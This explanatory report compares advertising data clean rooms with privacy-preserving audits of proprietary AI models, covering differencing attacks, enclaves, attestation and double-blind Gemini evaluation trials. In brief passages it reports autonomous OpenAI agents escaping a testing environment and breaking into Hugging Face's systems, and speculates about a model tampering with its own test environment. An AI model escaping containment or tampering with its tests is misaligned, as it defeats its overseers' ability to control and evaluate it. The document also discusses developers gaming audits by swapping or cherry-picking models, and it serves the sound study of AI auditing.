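# Data clean rooms as a model for auditing proprietary AI systems

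## What is a data clean room, and what does it protect?

When an outside auditor tests a proprietary AI system, both the auditor and the company that owns the model (the developer) have something to keep secret. The developer will not release the model, because anyone with a copy can run it. The auditor does not want to reveal the test, because a developer that has seen the questions can train the model to pass. Companies that trade in customer data have had a similar problem for years, and many now use a data clean room, a computing service where parties combine data and run permitted analyses under rules about what may leave.

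In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, illustrated the idea with a newspaper and a grocery store. The store has advertised in the newspaper and wants to know whether the advertisement led to any sales. The newspaper has a list of its subscribers and the store has a list of who bought what, so answering the question requires matching the two. Either company could send its list to the other, but the receiver would then hold a copy of a valuable asset and many people's personal details. In a clean room, the companies can get the sales figure without learning much else, provided they have set the rules well.

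The name comes from the dust-free rooms in chip factories. Massey (2024), in a primer for the Future of Privacy Forum, thinks "data mud room" would be more accurate, since companies go there to do risky work they want to keep away from their other systems. In older versions, the parties pooled their data under a contract and promised to delete it afterwards. Software clean rooms date back to May 2017, when Google announced Ads Data Hub. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google had stopped exporting the user-level identifiers advertisers relied on to measure their campaigns, which left the clean room as their only option.

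### One job from start to finish

In *Data Clean Rooms* (2025), the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade body for online advertising, distinguishes three roles. Contributors supply data, a provider runs the room, and a user sends queries and receives results. One company can fill more than one role. In the grocery example, both companies contribute data, the store is also the user, and a cloud company is probably the provider.

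Each company first connects its data to the clean room. The newspaper's table might have a row for each subscriber, with a mark against those who saw the advertisement, and the store's might have a row for each loyalty-card purchase. Companies rarely upload unaltered email addresses. PPC Land reports that they usually at least remove spaces, convert everything to lower case and apply a hash function, which always turns the same address into the same string of characters. Some clean rooms need a copy of the data in the provider's own storage, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reads the data from each company's existing storage when a query runs.

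Next, the room matches the records. If both companies hashed the same address, the two strings are equal and the rows belong to the same person. A stricter method, the PAIR protocol, avoids giving either company a comparable string. Each company encrypts its own identifiers with a secret key, then encrypts the other's encrypted list. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the same address becomes the same doubly encrypted string on both lists, and nobody has to decrypt anything to find the match.

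Then an analyst at the store writes a query. AWS's *Comparison controls* describes a very similar case with a publisher and an advertiser. The publisher lets the advertiser join the two tables on the user's ID and filter by campaign, and requires every row of output to represent at least 100 distinct users. The advertiser can then count the people who appear in both tables. A query about the single user U-88231 fails because the room blocks any comparison between the ID column and a particular ID.

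Finally, the room checks the result against the remaining constraints (the rules that limit which analyses run or which results may leave) and exports it if it passes. For the grocery store, the export might be one row giving the number of subscribers who saw the advertisement and the number of those who bought the product. The IAB points out that companies also use clean rooms to produce output on individuals rather than totals, for instance to add details to a customer's profile or to build a list of people for the next campaign. Whether anyone's records leave the room depends on what the contributors agreed to.

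### How the constraints work, and how to get round one

The simplest constraint is a minimum number of users per row of results. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* gives an example in which three campaigns reached 314, 2,718 and 18 users, and the third row is removed because 18 is below the minimum of about 20. That minimum applies when the customer chooses to have random noise added to the results. For customers who choose exact figures, which Google protects with "difference checks", the minimum is about 50. For queries that touch only clicks and conversions, it is about 10.

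A group minimum is rather weak protection on its own. AWS's *Considerations and limitations* shows why with two salary queries. The first sums the salaries in the sales department and returns 1,000,000. The second leaves out Jane and returns 950,000, so Jane earns 50,000. If the department has twenty people and the minimum is ten, both queries are permitted, since they cover twenty and nineteen people. This is a differencing attack, which reveals information about one person or item by comparing two permitted results that differ only by that person or item.

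Raising the minimum group size does not help much. Someone who can query the total salary for a department both with and without Jane can subtract one from the other to get her salary, whether the department has twenty people or twenty thousand. A contributor can forbid filters on the name column, but any combination of permitted filters that only Jane satisfies, such as her postcode and age band, can still be used to exclude her. AWS tells its customers to assume that the person running queries and the other contributors are all trying to extract individual records, and that they are colluding.

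Google's older defence is to compare each new result with earlier ones. Google's *Difference checks* gives the example of a campaign that shows 400 users in one job and 401 in the next. The clean room drops that campaign's row from the second result because the difference could expose one person. If the totals of two whole tables are too close, it drops the entire second table. An honest customer who reruns a weekly report after a few new users have arrived can also lose rows, and Google now calls the method a legacy option that often removes data unpredictably.

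The newer option is to add noise to the results. Google's *Noise injection* describes a system that caps how much any one user can contribute to a total, adds up the capped contributions, adds a random number whose typical size is proportional to the cap, and drops rows with too few users. In one of Google's examples, a true count of 35 becomes 38. The error is larger in another row of the same table, where 142 becomes 182.

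Suppose that, in the attack on Jane, the cap is 100,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 100,000. Each of the two sums is then uncertain by that much, and the difference between them is uncertain by about 141,000 (100,000 times the square root of two). An estimate of 50,000 give or take 141,000 reveals almost nothing about her pay. The department's total is off by about 10%. For a department of 2,000 people with the same average salary, the same noise would change the total by only 0.1%, so the protection reduces accuracy a lot for small groups but very little for large ones.

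An attacker can get around noise by repeating the query. If every answer carries fresh noise, averaging a hundred answers makes the error ten times smaller and exposes Jane's salary again. Noise therefore needs a limit on repeated queries. Ads Data Hub has a data access budget, which caps how many times a customer can use a given piece of data, and in noise mode Google adds stricter limits on recomputing the same figure. AWS (2025) introduced budgets in October 2025, which can apply per day, week or month, or for the lifetime of the data. The data's owner can reset an AWS budget at any time, so the protection depends on the owner choosing not to.

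Differential privacy uses noise and a budget to guarantee mathematically that the answers to queries would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's records were in the data. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how close the probabilities must be. The probability of any given result with a person's records in the data may be at most e^ε times its probability without them, and vice versa. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1. Privacy losses add up across queries, so ten such queries can together reach ε = 1, a factor of about 2.7. A careful owner therefore sets a total in advance and stops answering when it runs out. AWS offers differential privacy as an option that a contributor has to turn on, with epsilon as a finite budget. For now, a contributor cannot combine it with AWS's group minimums or its limits on comparisons.

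### Trusting the operator

The protections described so far restrain the person who queries the data, but not the company that runs the clean room. The IAB calls it a myth that personal data never "moves" to a clean room, because the software processes the records even if it deletes them straight after a query. In the ordinary design, contributors have only contracts and the operator's reputation to assure them that nobody looked at the records.

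This concern arose in a 2026 merger. LiveRamp, a data company that had bought the clean-room firm Habu two years earlier, agreed to be taken over by Publicis, a French advertising group. Clients of Publicis's competitors send their data through LiveRamp, and the FTC complained that Publicis would gain access to sensitive data about companies it does not serve. *FTC clears Publicis’ LiveRamp deal with five years of equal access* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the terms of the order that the agency proposed on October 19. The order requires Publicis to build firewalls between itself and that data. An independent auditor will check compliance every six months for two years and then annually for three more, and any LiveRamp customer can ask for an audit of how Publicis treats its data. This is a competition case and doesn't settle any question of privacy law, but it gives an idea of how much supervision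 a regulator thought necessary once the operator had a reason to look at the data.

Hardware can also protect data from the operator. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software running in an enclave. The newspaper can therefore encrypt its subscriber list and withhold the key until attestation shows that the enclave is running only the agreed program.

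Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms Preview* describes a clean room product with attestation at each step and a protected log of what happened. It is still in limited preview, and Microsoft tells customers not to use it in production or for personal data. Draft guidelines from the IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, strongly recommend encryption in rooms that use an attested enclave, so that the operator never sees the raw values. The comment period closed on September 4, 2026. Where there is no enclave, PPC Land reports, the draft calls for hashing the values as well, in case the encryption fails. This fallback is much weaker. Matching relies on a stable string for each person, which also makes tracking possible, and the FTC warned in July 2024 that hashed identifiers can still be used to track people.

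An enclave hides the inputs from the operator but makes the outputs no less revealing. An analyst who is allowed to run both salary queries will still learn Jane's salary, even in the most secure enclave, so a clean room that uses an enclave needs the same thresholds, noise and budgets as any other.

### What protection the rooms give in practice

The FTC staff post that supplied the newspaper and grocery store example is mainly a warning that most clean-room services do not preserve privacy by default. A clean room differs from an ordinary data transfer in its constraints, which work only if someone designs them properly, turns them on and monitors them. Many services initially let both parties see all of the data, so a forgotten setting can expose everything. Each room also adds a place from which data can leak. The staff give the example of a service that does not require two-factor authentication,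 where one stolen password could compromise millions of people.

The post also argues that clean rooms protect the seller of data but may leave the people in the records worse off. A company can use a clean room to compare its customer file with a seller's and buy only the records that fill its gaps. The seller gives away no records for free, but data about people becomes easier to sell. The customers of the newspaper and the store are not parties to the agreement between the two businesses.

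Clean-room companies mostly accepted the first point but disputed how far it applied to them. AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* collected their replies. Matt Karasick of LiveRamp agreed that a clean room guarantees nothing, but he objected to describing clean rooms as a way to share data and said that proper use leaves an audit trail showing that the rules were followed. Lauren Wetzel, chief executive of InfoSum, argued that the label is often misused and that a "true" clean room has its protections on from the start. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group that had asked the FTC to investigate, called clean rooms "a tactic to convince uninformed regulators that somehow privacy is protected".

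The vendors' manuals mostly support the FTC staff's view of defaults. AWS applies no restrictions on comparisons unless a contributor configures them. Ads Data Hub imposes its checks on every customer, but Google both runs the room and owns the data that most needs protecting, so it has its own reasons to be strict. Wetzel's definition describes a good clean room well enough, but it doesn't much help a contributor work out what a particular product will do by default. Massey's primer, published two months before the FTC post, sorts clean rooms by what safeguards back up the contract: none (rare, and high-risk even at best), filters on inputs and outputs (common, moderate risk), controls on how the parties match identities (common, low risk if done well), or custom cryptography (rare, low risk, hard to build).

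Staff wrote the post, no commissioner signed it, and it was not an enforcement action. The IAB's white paper took much the same view five months later, listing automatic compliance with privacy law among the "myths" about clean rooms. The European Data Protection Board has since addressed two of the underlying issues in draft guidance on anonymisation in general, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it adopted for consultation in July. The guidelines warn that information about individuals can be inferred from aggregate data as well as from individual records, which is the problem in Jane's case. They also treat contractual promises as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract. On that view, data in a clean room that relies on a contract alone could not be called anonymous.

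## Does the comparison fit the auditing of AI models?

Some people who build tools for AI audits already call them clean rooms. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a "verifiable clean room" to which the developer brings its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the auditor brings a set of questions and the code to run them. A secure enclave runs the test and gives the auditor only the results of the computation both sides agreed to. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, offers a platform for running software in enclaves, so they have a reason to favor the comparison. It is still a natural comparison, because the newspaper and the grocery store also wanted a figure computed from data that each kept secret from the other. How well it fits depends on what any such arrangement must achieve.

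### A checklist from outside advertising

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides such a list. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces chosen rules about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may do with it. A secret ballot, for example, lets everyone learn the count without learning how anyone else voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

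Three obstacles make it hard to share information safely. The most basic is copying, because once someone has a copy of the information, nothing technical stops them from misusing it. The second is bundling, which means that one fact is hard to share without others. A driving licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows everything else printed on the card, and a bar wouldn't accept the date of birth cut out from the rest. People often deal with both problems by appointing a trusted third party. This creates the third obstacle, recursive oversight, because the third party now sees everything and somebody has to watch it. The operator of an ordinary clean room is in this position.

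Overcoming the obstacles takes some mix of five components, which Trask and colleagues explain with a letter:

- Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, as the postal service does with a sealed envelope.
- Output privacy stops the recipient from working out more than the sender meant to reveal. A letter writer achieves this by leaving sensitive details out.
- Input verification lets the recipient check where the information came from, as a signature does.
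- Output verification lets the recipient check that the processing went as agreed. A wax seal shows that nobody tampered with the letter on the way.
- Flow governance guarantees the agreed use to everyone with a stake in it, and settles who has the authority to change the rules. Here the letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open.

The paper's longer examples are medical and other research data, household energy meters and credit scoring. None concerns advertising, and credit scoring is close to an AI audit. Lenders keep their scoring algorithms secret, arguing that consumers would game a published algorithm and competitors would copy it. Trask and colleagues suggest that output verification could let outside auditors test an algorithm for fairness while it stays secret.

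*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which has three of the same authors, applies the idea directly to AI. It adds a fourth obstacle, the edit problem, which is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. For example, someone could modify a model after its audit. The paper also goes through the five components for outside scrutiny of frontier models (the most capable ones). The table compares such an audit with an advertising clean room.

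| Component | Advertising clean room | Model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Neither company sees the other's customer records. The operator might. | The auditor does not see the weights, and the developer does not see the test. |
| Output privacy | Group minimums, noise and budgets keep results from exposing a person. | Results must not help the auditor rebuild the model or the developer reconstruct the test. |
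| Input verification | Each company would like to know that the other's records are genuine. | The auditor needs proof that the model under test is the one customers use. |
| Output verification | The room ran the permitted query on the agreed data. | The whole test ran, and nobody altered its code. |
| Flow governance | The contributors set the constraints and can change them. | Someone must decide which tests may run, who sees the results and who can stop the audit. |

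### What carries over

The basic structure of a data clean room carries over well to AI audits, since both involve two parties with secrets who agree on a computation with a limited result. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the privacy problem in a way that covers both. Let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_A the information the auditor requires from the developer. Let P_A and R_D be the same with the roles reversed. There is a privacy problem if P_D and R_A overlap, and it is mutual if P_A and R_D also overlap.

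Matching customers requires both the newspaper's list and the store's, so each has data to protect from the other. In an audit, the developer has the model's weights, training data and design details to protect. It is less obvious what the auditor has to protect, since the model can answer the auditor's questions without the developer reading them. But the developer wants assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed bounds, and the easy way to get it is to watch, which reveals the test. When auditors work through the developer's own interface, the developer can see the test by default. The developer may promise not to log anything, but the auditor cannot check.

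A clean room can avoid the recursive oversight problem because the two sides agree on the rules beforehand and nobody has to watch after that. *TRUCE* (2024) describes two versions for AI benchmarks. In one, a trusted third party receives both the model and the questions, so the problem returns. In the other, an enclave replaces the third party, which reduces the problem.

### A close fit: the US government's demo

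The comparison works best when the data that need protecting are people's records. xD, a technology group at the US Census Bureau, built a demonstration of such an audit, described in *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025). Suppose a government agency wants to know whether a model it built is less accurate for some demographic groups, but it does not collect demographic data. The Census Bureau does, but Lazovich notes in *Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection* (2024) that legal, policy and ethical constraints often prevent agencies that hold such data from sharing it.

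The agency runs its model on people for whom it knows the right answers, and marks each person 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The bureau prepares a list of the people in one demographic group. A cryptographic protocol then finds the overlap between the two lists without showing either side who is in it. Both sides learn N, the number of people in the overlap, and the agency also learns K, the sum of their marks. The model's accuracy for the group is K/N. If K/N is 360/400 for one group and 200/250 for another, the model is right 90% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second.

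This protocol came from advertising. *Private Intersection-Sum Protocols with Applications to Attributing Aggregate Ad Conversions* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google used it to measure how many people saw an advertisement and then bought the product, and how much they spent. The same protocol can audit a model by summing its correct answers instead of the amounts spent.

The fit is close partly because the demo leaves out the hard part of auditing a proprietary system. The model never enters the protocol. The agency runs it privately and submits a column of ones and zeros, so the weights are safe, but nothing shows that the marks are accurate. Google cautions in *Private Join and Compute*, the notes to its open-source version, that the protocol does not check whether inputs are "real", and advises users to consider whether anyone has an incentive to lie. An agency checking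 its own model for its own information has little reason to lie, but a company facing an outside audit might submit more ones. The agency is also the only party that learns K. Ion and colleagues describe a reversed version that would give the sum to the other side, which is closer to what an outside auditor would need.

False inputs can compromise privacy as well as accuracy. Suppose the agency gives one person a mark of 1,000,000. If the sum for a group of 400 comes back as 1,000,359, the agency learns that the person belongs to that group, even if the protocol enforces a minimum group size. Google recommends removing such outliers, but here the agency would have to remove the outlier it added. Falzon and Tang (2025), in *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, found four practical attacks on a more general version of the protocol that use permitted outputs to recover who is in the other party's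 data and the values attached to them. Walton and Lazovich (2024), in *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, acknowledge privacy attacks as a drawback of the method. They also looked at differential privacy, which offers a stronger guarantee but adds noise that makes the measured gap between groups less certain. The demo used only public data, and xD presents it as a first step.

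### A model has no crowd to hide in

Group minimums and noise both hide a person among other people. But a proprietary model is a single asset, and the audit is supposed to reveal something about it.

The definition of differential privacy illustrates the difficulty. If it were applied at ε = 0.1 with the model itself as the record to be hidden, replacing one model with another could hardly change the probability of any result. If a dangerous model failed the audit half the time, a harmless one would have to fail at least 45% of the time. The audit would protect the model but be useless. A larger ε makes the audit more informative only by letting the result depend more on which model is being audited.

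Developers are worried about other risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, lists seven categories of security risk from giving auditors access, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities and access that persists after it should have ended. None involves picking one record out of many. The danger comes from what an auditor can piece together from many results. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal some of its internal dimensions. A budget therefore still makes sense in an audit, but as a cap on how much information leaves, which is the approach taken in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*.

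This objection applies only to the developer's secret. The auditor's test usually contains many questions, and the developer can learn very little about any one of them from a total score over a thousand. Group minimums can therefore still protect the test and any personal records the audit uses, but not the weights.

### The developer may submit a different model

Companies that use clean rooms for advertising have some reason to distrust each other's data. A newspaper could pad its list with subscribers who never saw the advertisement, and the room would attribute their purchases to the advertisement. But the store has its own sales figures and can stop buying space if the campaigns do not seem to pay. Ion and colleagues chose a protocol that assumes both sides follow it honestly, because protection against cheating costs much more and contracts or code audits can cover some of the risk.

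An audited developer has a stronger motive to cheat. The version of a model that does best on a safety test may refuse more requests, or be less useful in other ways, than the version customers want to pay for. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this gives developers a reason to swap versions between the test and the release. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars used steering position, speed and other signals to detect an emissions test and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need to build in a way to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

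Input verification is therefore essential, though the US demo could manage without it. A modest improvement would be to give each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. An auditor could then say which version it tested, though someone would still have to check that the identifier is on the right model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a test ran on the relevant model without disclosing its details.

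The edit problem arises later, when customers start using the product. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a trusted registry of models and audits that users could check the system they are using against. *Attestable Audits* (2025) develops a protocol for this, in which an enclave runs the test and a public registry holds the attested result. The deployed system also has to prove what it is running each time, or the check won't mean much. A developer could keep the audited weights but change the safety filters or the way the model generates its answers, so the proof would need to cover those as well.

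### The developer can veto the audit

The newspaper and the store both want the sales figure. According to Ion and colleagues, taking on the cost and complexity of a cryptographic system requires a strong business benefit. An audit may bring a developer some credibility, but a bad result could delay its product or damage its reputation.

A right of refusal works differently in an AI audit than in a clean room. A clean-room contributor usually blocks a query to protect its customers' records or its own business. An AI developer may block a test to protect trade secrets or to avoid an unwelcome answer, and outsiders can't tell which. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google model in which code could run only after both sides had approved it. That rule also protects the auditor, but it gives the developer a say in what the auditor finds out.

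The developer has power over an audit before anyone writes a query. Bucknall and colleagues note that outside evaluations mostly rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them without consequence. The auditor needs the access and has little to bargain with. An enclave doesn't fix this, because it can only enforce an agreement the two sides have already reached.

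One reply is to keep the researchers' code private from the model's owner. OpenMined, a group that builds software for such audits, describes work on this in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*. A developer that cannot read the tests can still refuse the whole audit, but would find it much harder to reject only the awkward parts.

Bluemke and colleagues suggest sharing control with third parties, such as funding bodies or groups that represent vulnerable people, so that sensitive models become available only when several parties approve. If every party must approve, each new party adds another veto. To remove the developer's veto, the rule would have to let the others outvote it, for example by requiring approval from any two of three parties. A developer would have to accept that rule in advance, which brings back the bargaining problem.

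The law can deal with that more directly. Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. A legal duty to grant access removes the option of walking away, though the parties would still need a way to settle disputes over particular tests. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly drafted requirement could seriously compromise the model's security.

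Developers have a reasonable case for being involved in audits. After one early audit of an Anthropic model, the company's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they propose giving auditors more information about the model, even if the auditors rediscover things the developer already knew. That seems right for tests meant to expose a developer's failings, but less obviously so when both sides are trying to understand a fault.

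### Auditors often do not know their questions in advance

A store using a clean room can ask the same question about every advertising campaign, but many audits begin with a suspicion, and the questions change as the auditor learns more. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a tool that checks whether a particular item is in a training dataset. It might settle a copyright complaint, but it would not help much in finding kinds of harmful material the auditor had not thought of.

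Accident investigations are even harder to plan. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigators were three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). If both sides had needed a day to review the code for each new line of inquiry, the researchers could have followed about six.

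Advertising clean rooms let analysts write new queries as long as they satisfy the constraints, and an audit could likewise approve types of operation instead of individual scripts. But a rule such as "at least 100 users per row" makes it possible to check an unfamiliar advertising query quickly and mechanically. A model can't be hidden in an aggregate the way a user can, so it is much harder to write a rule that separates a harmless new result from one that reveals something valuable.

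Another kind of clean room is better suited to open-ended work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses the term for a locked-down workspace, modelled on the rooms where companies review each other's documents before a merger and where officials read classified papers. A reviewer can explore freely on a virtual desktop with the clipboard and screen capture disabled. However, the room logs everything the reviewer does, and if the developer can read the logs, it can see what the test involves. An auditor may have to choose between keeping the test secret and exploring freely, or do each in a separate room.

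### Who chooses the rules

A system could satisfy all five components and still do harm. Trask and colleagues give the example of a company that trains an algorithm on people's encrypted online activity, uses differential privacy to protect every individual, and then manipulates them with what it has learned. They say one must always ask "ideal for whom?" about an ideal flow of information, since a system's designers and its users may want quite different things. FTC staff had a similar worry about the people whose records pass through clean rooms.

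In an audit, the developer and the auditor may agree on the rules without the public having any say. They could agree, for instance, that the developer sees the results first and decides whether to publish them, and an enclave would enforce that rule like any other. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the test was any good. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest accrediting auditors, or keeping tests secret only where the subject demands it, as with national security. Either would give outsiders some reason to trust a result they cannot check, provided that someone other than the developer chooses the accreditor.

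## What happened when developers and auditors tried it?

OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017, wrote the software behind the main trials so far. Its core product is PySyft, a free Python library. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how it works. An outside researcher proposes a question, the owner of the data or model approves it, and the researcher gets the answer without learning anything else about the owner's system. In the deployments the paper describes, the owner could refuse any question.

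### Early audits of recommendation systems

After the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, more than 120 governments, online companies and civil society groups formed the Christchurch Call to tackle extremist content online. In 2022 it began working to let independent researchers study the algorithms that choose what people see. OpenMined tried PySyft with the French video site Dailymotion in 2023, and ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

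Dailymotion put a table on a secure server that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the site's algorithm recommended it. Using mock data, researchers wrote code to test whether the algorithm favored sexually suggestive videos, then sent it to Dailymotion with an explanation of what it would do. After Dailymotion approved the code, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner report that the company avoided a long legal review because the researchers never saw the real data.

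This was a fairly easy case, since only Dailymotion had anything to keep secret and the researchers were happy to show their code. The researchers also had to take the company's word that its table was complete. Beers and Toner list checks against deleted records as something OpenMined might add later.

### A rehearsal with public data

The next trial was designed for cases where both sides have secrets to protect. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that OpenMined ran with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. But neither organisation contributed anything confidential. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's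 tests.

Each organisation set up a server with its asset and a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the test using only the mocks, then submit the code with rules for how it would use the real assets. Staff on both sides read and approved the code. The model and the questions then travelled over encrypted connections to an enclave on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to run large models. It ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

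With everyone on one call, agreeing and running the job took 28 minutes 3 seconds, including 1 minute 11 seconds for transfer and computation. People spent the other 96% or so of the time working out and approving what to run. This is probably an underestimate for a real audit, because a security team guarding unreleased weights would want to read the code much more carefully than GPT-2 requires.

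Another gap in the pilot was that the researcher could see the model's architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to many developers. Participants also had to deal with a lot of technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign that a result was sound, like the padlock browsers show for secure websites.

The US government began its own work with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, model or test must stay confidential.

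### Testing Gemini with secret prompts

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real stakes for both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem of leaked test questions to a student accidentally seeing exam questions in advance. Contracts and promises not to log prompts may not prevent such accidents. In the technical paper on the trial, Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models examined.

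Two auditors tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first was AVERI, a nonprofit that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits. This was an unusual role for AVERI, which works on standards and doesn't perform audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Its prompts came from MLCommons, the group behind AILuminate, a benchmark of how models respond to hazardous requests. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* For the trial, AVERI used a reserve set of prompts that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

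AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Google supplied the model and the cloud, and OpenMined supplied PySyft.

AVERI's test ran on a virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues call the model "frontier-class", which seems too strong for a model that fits on one GPU. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need at least thirteen H100s to hold them. As a next step, they propose linking many enclaves over encrypted connections.

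Google's announcement, the technical paper and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* do not give a score for either test. They show that the organisations could carry out the procedure, but they give a customer no information about how safely Gemini behaves. The accounts also come from the participants, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders.

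Keeping the prompts secret would not stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a leading lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer.

### How each side can check the enclave

Enclaves were designed to protect a customer from the company that runs the computer. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers who don't trust each other share one enclave, so each needs to know exactly what software will handle its secrets. Trask and colleagues describe three mechanisms for this.

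The first is measurement. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to PySyft. Changing a layer changes its hash. The chip signs a report of these hashes, called the attestation. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in the report. A party that encrypts its data with that key knows that only the enclave described in the report can read it.

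A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Reproducible builds tie the hash to public source code, which always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can compile the code, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the report. An auditor without the skills to do this can rely on someone else, and one honest person can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch.

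In the last step, verification, each party checks the report for itself. It confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the report includes a new random number the party sent to the enclave, which rules out an old report. It then compares each hash with the expected value and releases its data only if they all match. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed-source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those, though a party can reject versions it considers too old.

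Software can match its expected hash and still be insecure. If an enclave allowed remote login, an administrator could change the code after the check, so the enclave's operating system needs to run without remote login, a keyboard, a mouse or a screen. The paper's measurements happen as software loads, so catching a later change would take another mechanism. This casts doubt on one of the paper's more speculative ideas, that if an advanced model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt.

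### Agreeing on code that neither side fully reveals

The GPT-2 pilot relied on both sides reading all the code. For a commercial model, the code that runs it may be a trade secret, and so may the auditor's method of analysis. Trask and colleagues propose the following procedure for a double-blind evaluation:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor gathers the prompts and the code for the test.
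2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both request an attestation and verify it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test. For an ordinary chatbot, it may be enough to name a standard interface.
5. Each uploads its real assets and code, with the secret parts of the code blacked out.
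6. Each reviews what the other has submitted and decides whether to approve it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

An allow-list lets an auditor approve code with parts blacked out. Even a secret program consists of small operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The parties agree on a list of operations that cannot send data over a network or write it somewhere it might leak from. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the hidden sections use only operations on the list. This shows the auditor that the hidden sections cannot send the prompts out, without revealing how the developer's code works.

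The allow-list does not determine how much the approved result may reveal. If an auditor's hidden code could read the weights, simple arithmetic would be enough to copy some of them into the output, so the parties would still need some form of egress control. This was less of a problem in the Gemini test, where AVERI received the model's responses to prompts, much as an ordinary customer would.

The procedure still requires a lot of human work. Trask and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing power. They would like the checks to become as simple as looking for the padlock in a browser, as participants in the 2024 pilot had requested.

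### Where the auditor still had to trust Google

The paper acknowledges three ways in which the Gemini test fell short of this design. Gemini's software uses proprietary Google code, and replacing it with open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or have it checked against an allow-list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

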